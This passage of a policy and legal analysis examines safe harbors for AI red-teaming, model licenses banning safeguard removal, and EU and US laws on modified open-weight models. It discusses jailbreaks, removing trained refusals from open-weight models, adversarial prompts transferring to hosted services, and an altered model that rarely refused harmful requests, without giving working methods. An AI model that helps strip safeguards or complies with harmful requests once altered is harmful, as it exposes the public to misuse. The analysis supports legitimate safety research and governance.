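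The policy also limits charges against people who break terms of service. Prosecutors will not treat using a false name or creating a fictional account as a crime merely because a website forbids it. But if the operator expressly withdraws permission, for instance in a letter that the user receives and understands, the department will treat any later access as unauthorized. Reid Southen opened new Midjourney accounts after the company had banned earlier ones. If a ban had come with an unambiguous written notice, the policy might not have protected his later testing, at least if Midjourney had complained.

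The policy is only internal guidance. It states that it creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and it does not mention charges under other federal laws, such as Section 1201.

It also does not affect private lawsuits. Under the Act, victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges, according to a Congressional Research Service overview, and companies have shown some willingness to call unwelcome testing hacking. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

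The definition also poses a problem for AI research because it covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". The same limit makes it doubtful that the security-research exemption covers studies of bias. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but had received no further guidance by January 2026.

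### The proposal for AI research

The idea of a safe harbor for AI testing comes mainly from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that terms of service generally prohibited the methods researchers use to find safety problems. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some researchers responded by choosing less sensitive topics or sharing results only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, they omit people deterred from doing the research at all, so they may understate the problem.

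Under a proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, bring no claim under the DMCA, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Under the other promise, a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would let suspended researchers appeal and would restore their accounts if it had made a mistake. Universities or nonprofits could help tell researchers from criminals by vetting applicants, and could take responsibility for any misuse of the access they granted.

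In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court could later examine whether they had complied. Longpre and colleagues regard this review as the main protection against abuse and object to policies that make the company the sole judge of good faith.

Even a broad safe harbor from a company would leave some legal risk, because a company cannot waive criminal law. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate even in a test. This risk is greater with a modified model, which may produce material that the original's safeguards would have prevented.

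More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbor for good-faith research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that such protection would add to the evidence on AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed conditions for a safe harbor in law, including responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive information, and noted that developers could promise much the same protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

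Longpre and others followed the proposal in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then designed a reporting system after comparing 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts. They found that AI developers' channels accept reports only about the developer's own systems, even though one flaw may affect many companies' models. Someone who finds such a flaw has to work out who is affected and fill in a different form for each. FLARE-AI lets them send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies.

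### What developers have promised

As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have made both promises in full. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that most existing protections covered only conventional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

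The 2024 proposal lists three partial exceptions. After reading a draft of it, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Cohere allowed adversarial tests if researchers disclosed their findings appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic had begun paying for new jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests.

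On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them. The safe harbor covers tests of behavior specific to AI systems, including attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

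HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research applies only if an organization adopts it, whereas its older safe harbor for conventional security research applies to new programs by default. Adopting the AI safe harbor does not extend a program to systems it didn't already cover. HackerOne (2026) listed Anthropic among its customers when it announced the AI safe harbor, but did not name any AI developer that had adopted it.

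Developers have widened their bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public program for safety problems, including attacks that hijack a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular dangers. For its bounty on biological risks, OpenAI chooses among applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may find serious flaws through such a bounty, but the company decides who takes part and can restrict what they publish.

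Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January, allows testers to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a flaw in Anthropic's own service, because the company can fix it.

A developer of open-weight models can adopt a safe harbor that does not cover altering those models. IBM (2025), which publishes open-weight models, promises to protect good-faith security research, but defines it as "accessing a computer" to test for a security flaw. Someone who alters an IBM model on their own computer is not accessing IBM's, and may be studying a problem that is not a security flaw.

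### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers by law. Belgium's protection has applied since February 2023, even when the system's owner has not agreed to the test. It was originally a general exemption from liability, but according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a 2024 law narrowed it to cover only listed offenses. The list includes unauthorized access, copying data, intercepting communications, and developing or possessing hacking tools, but not copyright infringement.

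The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency that administers the procedure, sets strict conditions. The researcher may not act with fraudulent or harmful intent, or do more than is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw. Installing malware, phishing and stealing passwords will usually be disproportionate. Within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, the researcher must send a short notice to both the agency and the organization responsible. A full report, with steps to reproduce the problem, is due within 72 hours of the discovery. A researcher who misses either deadline loses the protection.

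The researcher also needs the agency's consent to publish details of the flaw. The agency considers how serious the flaw is, whether a solution is in place, and how likely other people are to find and exploit it. If it has not decided within 90 days of a formal request, the researcher may assume that it does not object. Researchers may discuss a type of vulnerability in general terms without consent, as long as they do not identify the flaw, the organization or the method.

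These rules protect researchers only under Belgian law, and only for products and systems located in Belgium. The agency also cannot guarantee protection, because the judicial authorities decide whether someone has met the conditions.

Portugal published a similar rule in December 2025, and it came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). It exempts acts such as unauthorized access and data interception from punishment if the researcher's sole aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* reports that researchers may not disrupt services, alter data, or use phishing or malware. They must keep any data they collect confidential and delete it within ten days after the flaw is fixed. Researchers must report their findings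 to the national cybersecurity center even if they have the owner's consent.

Other countries are considering similar changes. Germany's justice ministry proposed a draft in November 2024, and the British government has said it will amend the Computer Misuse Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

Both laws are more useful to a security researcher than the Justice Department's policy, because a defendant can rely on them in court. But a researcher in Brussels who alters an open-weight model on a personal computer probably commits none of the listed offenses. Using the Belgian procedure would then subject the researcher to deadlines and a restriction on publication for unneeded protection. The procedure is voluntary, but a legislature that copied its conditions into a law on AI models would make them compulsory for work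 that is now lawful.

### Permission from whom?

Safe harbors usually begin with the owner of a system authorizing researchers to do something that would otherwise be trespassing. This works for Claude or ChatGPT because Anthropic and OpenAI operate the computers that run them. After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, no single organization controlled all the systems people ran it on.

HackerOne's promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and Z.ai does not control a downloaded copy of its model. Even if Z.ai owns copyright in the weights, a license such as MIT or Apache already permits altering them. The technical safe harbor offers even less, since using a downloaded copy requires no account that could be suspended.

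The Justice Department's definition also fits this research poorly. It requires researchers to use their results to improve the class of devices "to which the accessed computer belongs", but someone who alters a model at home is accessing their own laptop and is not studying its security. A rule for AI would have to refer to the safety of models and of the people their misuse could harm.

### Avoiding harm

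The condition that researchers avoid harm is easier to apply to a test than to a publication. A careless test of a hospital's network could interrupt treatment or expose patients' records. Removing the safeguards from a private copy of a model does neither, so the researcher mainly has to keep the altered weights secure and handle dangerous outputs carefully. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 could meet such a condition.

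Harm becomes hard to judge once the researcher publishes a general method. An ordinary software flaw affects specific versions of one product, so its finder can estimate how many people use them and how much damage an attacker could do. A method for removing refusals may work on many models, including ones that do not exist yet. The people who released the free automated tool in late 2025 could test it on the models of the time, but could not know what GLM-5.3 would be able to do about nine months later. They could expect models to improve, but a court would struggle to decide how much improvement they should have foreseen.

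One solution would be to judge the research by how it was conducted, and each publication by how much it adds to others' ability to remove safeguards. A paper that reports how often an altered model complies with harmful requests does little to help anyone remove a model's safeguards. Working code helps more, but it adds less if similar code is already available. Releasing the modified model would rarely be necessary to prove that the safeguards can be removed, so it would usually fail Belgium's test of necessity and proportionality.

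### Reporting first

Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer about a flaw before the public, works best when the developer can distribute a fix. For an open-weight model, a 90-day delay could help the developer train a more resistant successor, but it would not fix copies already downloaded. Portugal's deadline for deleting data runs from the date the flaw is repaired, so for such a model it might never start.

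A confidential report can still help somewhat after release, because many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. Z.ai could not change the model on those companies' servers, but a warning could lead them to add filters or watch for misuse. However, the researcher would need to reach every host, and the report is more likely to leak as more people receive it. Reporting before release would be even better. For example, Z.ai could have used outside findings during the two weeks it withheld GLM-5.3's weights.

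Belgium's rule on publication could lead to opposite results for open models. The agency might refuse permission indefinitely because existing copies can never be fixed, or it might grant permission because many people already know how to remove refusals and secrecy would be pointless. Granting permission seems right for a well-known technique. For a new method that defeats a safeguard designed to resist known methods, a short delay would be worthwhile if the developer had other models in preparation.

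### Where a safe harbor would still help

A safe harbor is most useful when research on an open model extends to a hosted one. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Longpre and colleagues cite several studies that removed safety measures this way without the companies detecting it. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that adversarial prompts they had developed on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

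A researcher testing whether a new method for open models also worked on a hosted service would need an account and would probably break the terms of service. All the usual safe-harbor conditions would make sense in that case, because the operator could authorize the test and repair the flaw before the researcher published. But the existing promises are weak here, since OpenAI's public safety program excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who feared losing an account might therefore publish the method without finding out that it also affected a service with millions of users.

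A safe harbor could also help when an open model's license forbids removing safeguards or lets the developer withdraw permission, because the developer then has legal claims it could waive. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's policy allowed it to revoke access rights even to Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download after accepting the license. Meta could not delete a researcher's copy, but it could claim that further use infringed its rights.

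A company that releases a model openly could promise not to sue over good-faith research, end the researcher's license because of it, or make a claim under Section 1201. The best place for that promise is the license, so that it accompanies every copy and applies even if the researcher reports to no one. HackerOne's wording would need to cover models the company has released as well as systems it controls.

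Developers could lose little by offering a safe harbor, at least to researchers who alter models privately or publish papers describing the results. They might reasonably refuse to extend it to releasing modified models that anyone can download. A safe harbor for publishing code would be harder to agree on, because other researchers need the code to check the results, but it also saves a criminal most of the work.

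## Model licenses that forbid removing safeguards

A developer can forbid safeguard removal in a model's license, even if no law forbids it. Meta, Google and NVIDIA have done so, although by 2026 all three were moving to permissive licenses, which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps certain notices. Where a ban still applies, it mainly binds people who accepted the license, and a developer would struggle to recover much money from them. The developer could enforce the ban against everyone else through copyright, but only if copyright protects model weights.

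### The wording in the main releases

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users agree not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or enable functions that Meta has disabled. They also agree not to "facilitate" any such action, which could cover publishing code that removes safeguards.

Meta added this wording to its Llama policies in September 2024, with the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* do not contain it. Meta's similar clause for another model, Chameleon, omits the word "intentionally". That word protects ordinary businesses, because Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama for more languages if they follow the policy, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

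The older Llama policies still restrict safety research because they ban using the model to create malicious code. A researcher could remove Llama 3's refusals without breaking an express ban, then breach the policy by asking the altered model for malware to test whether the removal had worked.

"Safety measures" probably includes safety training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers describe training with human feedback as a way to reduce the likelihood of outputs that violate their policies. A court would probably reject a researcher's argument that Meta bans only using Llama 4 to get around safety measures and that editing a file is not using the model, because the clause also mentions functions that Meta itself disabled.

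The February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally driving the model to act against the policy. The word "filters" fits a separate program better than refusals trained into the model, so the policy bans private alteration less clearly than Meta's does. Asking an altered Gemma model for malware would more clearly breach the policy.

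Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the use restrictions as an enforceable provision. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to restrict a copy stored on someone else's computer. These terms still govern the earlier Gemma models, but Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license in April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers should be able to build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

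The strictest clause is in NVIDIA's Open Model License, which automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass, disable or reduce the effectiveness of a safety guardrail without providing a substantially similar one suited to the intended use. The clause does not require intent, so a company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals could lose its license without knowing it. Another NVIDIA license also prohibits bypassing guardrails.

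In May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license written for AI models, for future releases in four model families. NVIDIA did not change the license on two earlier models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, according to its *LLM Info*. Meta also used a permissive license, Apache 2.0, for a newer model released in August (*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026).

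OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 as well. On a help page, OpenAI describes that license as subject to a separate usage policy, but its *Usage Policy* only requires users to comply with applicable law. Removing the models' safeguards therefore breaches neither document unless a law forbids it.

### GLM-5.3 and other Chinese models

According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), many Chinese developers adopted the MIT or Apache license in 2025, but some of the leading ones have since added restrictions. Most of the new terms concern money. The license for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026), requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. MiniMax M3's license also has a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses.

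GLM-5.3's license does not forbid removing safeguards. According to Blanco, it follows the MIT license almost word for word and adds an explicit right to fine-tune the model and make derivative works. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash uses the unmodified MIT license.

The full model's license adds one condition for companies that sell access to models and have revenue, including affiliates' revenue, of more than $10 billion over 12 months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model or its derivatives "for any commercial purpose" (quoted in Brand and Lambert). Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason.

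The condition almost certainly does not apply to a startup like Abliteration, but it may apply to Anthropic, which very probably exceeds the threshold. If testing a competitor's model counts as a commercial purpose, Anthropic would have needed Z.ai's approval before the study that criticized GLM-5.3's safeguards. A published safety study probably isn't commercial use, but the license doesn't define the term.

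### Promise or condition

A developer can enforce a license term by suing for breach of contract, arguing that the user promised to obey the term. It can also sue for copyright infringement, arguing that it let the user copy and alter the model only on condition that the user obeyed the term.

The damages a developer can recover depend on whether it sues for breach of contract or for copyright infringement. Contract damages normally compensate for a provable loss, which is hard to show for a model given away free. In a copyright case, a court can award damages without proof of loss, between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To qualify, the owner usually must have registered the copyright before the infringement began.

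The leading case on free software is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains and published it under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in its product without the authors' names or the required notices. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the license allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and under California law that phrase usually creates a condition. Katzer's copying could therefore be copyright infringement. The court reasoned that authors who charge nothing might otherwise have no effective remedy.

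For a breach to be copyright infringement, the license condition must also relate to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, World of Warcraft players had agreed not to use programs that play the game automatically. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking this agreement was not infringement, because running such a program did not copy or alter the game in a way that copyright controls. It also held that courts should read an ambiguous term as a promise rather than a condition.

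A ban on altering weights is more closely tied to copyright than Blizzard's rule was, because copyright owners control adaptations of their works. Typing a jailbreak prompt adapts nothing, so a ban on such prompts is no more closely tied to copyright than Blizzard's rule. Meta's clause covers both and does not clearly make compliance a condition of the license. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants permission to modify the model in one paragraph, separately requires users to follow the policy, and lets Meta terminate the license of anyone who does not. A court could easily read the policy as a set of promises, in which case Meta would have to terminate the license before further copying became infringement.

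The wording in a June 2024 version of NVIDIA's license is better suited to a copyright claim because it makes the user's rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance (NVIDIA, 2024).

### Where each claim can fail

No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the infringement claim fails however the license is worded. The contract claim can survive, because people can make binding promises about things nobody owns. But it is weaker against someone who got the file from a third party, because that person would not need Meta's permission and the license would offer little in exchange for the promise.

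A contract also requires agreement. Clicking "I Accept" is usually enough, but Meta also treats anyone who uses any part of Llama 4 as having agreed. Courts are more skeptical of agreement inferred from use. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court applying California law refused to bind people who had downloaded a free program without scrolling down to its terms. Someone who downloads a repackaged Llama model with no license file has an even stronger argument that they never agreed. That argument is weaker for anyone who has read the license and keeps using the model.

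Copyright law can also block a contract claim through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Section 301 of the copyright statute preempts state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract creates such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license on a database of telephone listings that copyright probably did not protect, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), where a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics had tried to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. The court held that copyright law preempted the website's contract claim.

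In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that X could not use its terms of service to control the copying of public posts that belonged to its users. The judge objected that X was trying to create its own private copyright system. A developer that claimed control over uncopyrightable weights would face the same objection.

Copyright law is more likely to preempt a promise not to alter a model than a promise not to use it for making malware. A promise not to alter the model closely resembles the right to control adaptations, so the wording that works best as a copyright condition may be the most likely to be unenforceable as a contract term. The malware promise is less vulnerable because it restricts conduct that copyright does not regulate.

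### A researcher, a stranger and a modified model

Suppose a university researcher downloads Llama 4 from Meta, clicks "I Accept" on the license, removes the model's refusals, and publishes a paper and working code. A stranger then finds a copy of Llama 4 that someone reposted without the license, runs the code on it, and uploads the modified model anonymously.

Meta has a contract with the researcher. It may also have one with the university, because the agreement covers an employer if the person accepting it acts on the employer's behalf and has authority to do so. To win a breach of contract claim, Meta would have to prove that the researcher accepted the terms and intentionally removed a safety measure. Download records and the paper would probably be enough. Publishing the code would probably count as facilitating removal by others, but publishing a paper that gave only refusal rates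 before and after the change probably would not.

Meta's simplest remedy is to terminate the license, after which the researcher must delete the model and stop using it. This would hurt a laboratory with other projects built on Llama, particularly if the university was the licensee. A claim for money is more difficult because Meta charged nothing for the model and would have to show that the researcher's breach caused it a measurable loss. If Meta blamed the researcher for the stranger's upload, the researcher could answer that the stranger acted independently and could have used other methods.

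The indemnity in Meta's agreement is a less obvious danger. It requires users to cover third-party claims "arising out of or related to" their use of the model. If a victim of the stranger's modified model sued Meta, Meta might ask the researcher to pay. University lawyers will notice this term, though a court could well find the connection too remote or the term too one-sided to enforce.

Meta could also sue the researcher for copyright infringement. It would have to prove that the weights are copyrightable, that it had registered them, and that the alteration fell outside its license. The researcher could argue fair use. To hold the researcher responsible for the stranger's infringement too, Meta would probably have to show that the researcher encouraged it or that the code had no substantial lawful use. Code that also works on Apache-licensed models does have a substantial lawful use.

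The stranger did more to spread the modified model but probably has no contract with Meta, having never seen its terms. Copyright applies even without a contract, so if it protects the weights, the stranger copied and distributed them without permission. Relying on Meta's license would not help, because the stranger would then have to accept its ban on removing safeguards. If copyright does not protect the weights, the stranger needed no license and Meta probably has no claim.

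Even with a good copyright claim, Meta would have to identify the stranger, perhaps through a subpoena to the hosting site, and then sue someone who might live abroad and have no money. Getting the page taken down would be quicker, but would not remove existing copies elsewhere.

### Enforcement so far

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, two American scholars of AI and law, found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that people regularly broke developers' terms, but that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Developers had only suspended accounts. Since then, no lawsuit, license termination or copyright takedown over removing safeguards from an open-weight model appears to have become widely known, though developers may have sent private warnings.

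Meta has tried to control the distribution of weights on other grounds. In March 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked, it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading them, and GitHub took the program down. That dispute concerned unauthorized copies, and no court considered whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. In 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks from its hosting site, but there is no indication that a developer had terminated anyone's license.

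Enforcement is lacking even though targets are available. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 4 must put "Llama" at the start of its name, so Meta could find many of the uploaders who obey that rule with a simple search. Cost and bad publicity may partly explain why developers hold back. A developer that sued would also risk a ruling that copyright does not protect weights, which would weaken every other term in its license.

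### Are these bans worth having?

Supporters of use restrictions can point out that a license takes effect as soon as a developer publishes it, applies in many countries, and can be tailored to one model. Large companies also tend to follow licenses even when the law is uncertain, because they have lawyers, as well as assets and reputations to protect. If a company like Abliteration built its product on Llama 4, a letter from Meta might frighten off customers or investors even without a lawsuit. GLM-5.3's security review uses this leverage well because it applies to a few very large hosting businesses, which Z.ai can identify and which could add safeguards or cut off customers.

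Those advantages largely disappear with anonymous uploaders, who may never see the license and have little reason to fear a lawsuit. University researchers are the most likely to obey, because their employers check contracts and they publish under their own names. Henderson and Lemley would leave many of these terms unenforceable, partly because the terms discourage good-faith research. They would prefer legislation that separates good uses of AI from bad ones.

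There is little direct evidence that bans on removing safeguards have deterred research on open-weight models. The complaints that Longpre and colleagues collected mostly concerned hosted services. Researchers can also avoid Meta's ban by choosing a model with a permissive license, which is getting easier. But they can't always substitute one model for another. If hospitals were using Llama 4, for instance, a study of Gemma 4 would not show how easily the hospitals' model loses its safeguards.

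A general ban on removing safeguards seems to do more harm than good, because it restricts the researchers whose work is most useful to the developer and barely affects the uploads that cause concern. A narrower license could let people alter a model privately and publish their results, but allow them to distribute the modified model only if it keeps comparable safeguards. Because distribution is one of the rights that copyright controls, this condition would fit *Jacobsen* and *MDY* better than Meta's broad promise does. It would still depend on copyright in the weights to bind people who never agreed to the license, and on someone being willing to enforce it.

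## AI statutes and bills that reach modified models

An AI statute can place duties on the company that trains a model or on the people who modify, distribute or use it. Nearly all the AI-specific rules passed or proposed by December 2026 place them on the original developer, and most apply only to very large models. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals will usually fall below every threshold.

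Rules against particular outputs, such as sexual images of children, are the main exception. They can reach a modifier however little the work cost.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it and placed it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk.

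The Act recognizes that people can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* notes that it does not specify when the person who does so becomes a provider. The Commission addressed this gap in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes the provider, according to this document, only if the change is significant for "the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

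Modifiers often cannot find out how much compute the developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fixed thresholds for these cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the thresholds are a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

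A modifier who crosses the threshold is responsible only for the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. If Z.ai fine-tunes GLM-5.3 further, the result is legally still the same model, and Z.ai remains responsible for all of it.

### The threshold in numbers

Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400 in computing. Suppose a data-center chip rents for $2 an hour and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The money then buys 2,200 hours, or about 7.9 million seconds, and at most 7.9 × 10²¹ operations. (In practice it buys fewer, because chips rarely run at full speed.)

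If GLM-5.3 is a systemic-risk model and the modifier does not know the model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly 420 times what the $4,400 budget could buy, so at the same prices a modifier would have to spend about $1.85 million to become a provider. The lower fallback threshold, for models without systemic risk, is still about four times what the whole budget could buy.

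For ordinary fine-tuning the gap is usually much wider. The compute needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a modifier who retrained every weight would have to process about a third as much text as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 5 trillion, far more than anyone needs to weaken a model's refusals.

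The compute figure is only an indication, however, and the underlying test concerns risk. Removing refusals does little to a model's generality or capabilities, but it can greatly change its systemic risk. The altered GLM-5.3 rarely refused clearly harmful requests, so the Commission could argue that the change was significant however little compute it took.

If that argument were accepted, the modifier would have a duty to reduce the risk created by removing the safeguards. Someone who uploads the model for free could do so only by restoring comparable safeguards, so the duty would amount to a ban on publishing the modified model. A company like Abliteration, which runs its altered model on its own servers, could comply more easily by adding filters and monitoring for misuse.

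The Commission still has good reasons to keep its compute threshold. Modifiers can estimate compute before they start, but few of them could assess systemic risk, and a looser test might cover a business whose harmless fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's refusals. The threshold gives modifiers certainty, but it depends on how much compute a modification uses, which has almost nothing to do with how dangerous it is to remove a model's safeguards.

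Whatever the threshold, the provider rules cover only the last of the four acts, supplying a modified model, and not the publication of papers or code. They apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside them. The EU AI Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, an exemption covered in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). A laboratory that privately alters a model to measure the danger therefore faces little legal risk under the Act.

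### The open-source exemption and enforcement

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers from preparing the technical documentation required of other providers if they release a model under a free and open-source license and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a limit that the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats.

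Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption, because it requires a license that permits use, modification and redistribution. GLM-5.3's license requires the largest companies to pass a security review before commercial use, and Llama 4's forbids removing safety measures. A ban on removing safeguards restricts modification, so a developer who imposes one might lose the exemption, though this would only mean more paperwork.

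The exemption's limit for systemic-risk models matters more. A company that publishes such a model has to consider what others will do with the weights, because nothing in the Act excuses it from assessing risks that appear only after release. The final code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, calls for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure and lists fine-tuning attacks as an example. That standard would be hard to meet with today's open-weight models. A regulator could conclude that the most capable ones should not be published at all, or it might accept that the developer had used the best methods available.

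The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", so it was unlikely to impose many penalties quickly.

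A recall would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission's power to evaluate an open-weight model before problems arise is therefore more useful than any power it can use afterward, provided the evaluation includes versions without safeguards.

### California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

California came closest to making developers responsible for modified copies of their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with their "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. It would have required developers, before releasing a covered model, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

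Under SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. That compute threshold is 30 percent of 10²⁶, close to the proportion the EU later chose. The bill would have expressly left responsibility for smaller modifications with the original developer, who would have had to plan for other people removing the safeguards. In the EU, a smaller modification also creates no new provider, but only the makers of systemic-risk models have to plan for it.

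Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. Safeguard removal is predictable, since it happens to nearly every popular open-weight model within days. Li's objection is stronger when applied to what developers could prevent. "Reasonable care" might have meant withholding the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, because no known method of hardening it would last. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model was possible to meet, because it covered only the copies they controlled.

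Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quotes his objection to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom also thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence.

Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and drops liability for derivatives. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment, before they release or substantially modify one. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What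 is California's AI safety law?*. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

These duties are less useful for open-weight models than they could be. The law sets no particular standard for the disclosures, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis, so a developer could test a model as released and report that it refuses nearly everything. For an open-weight model, readers would learn much more from a test with the refusals removed, which the law could have required with one more sentence.

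New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that both laws use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Neither law makes someone a regulated developer for altering another company's model using little compute.

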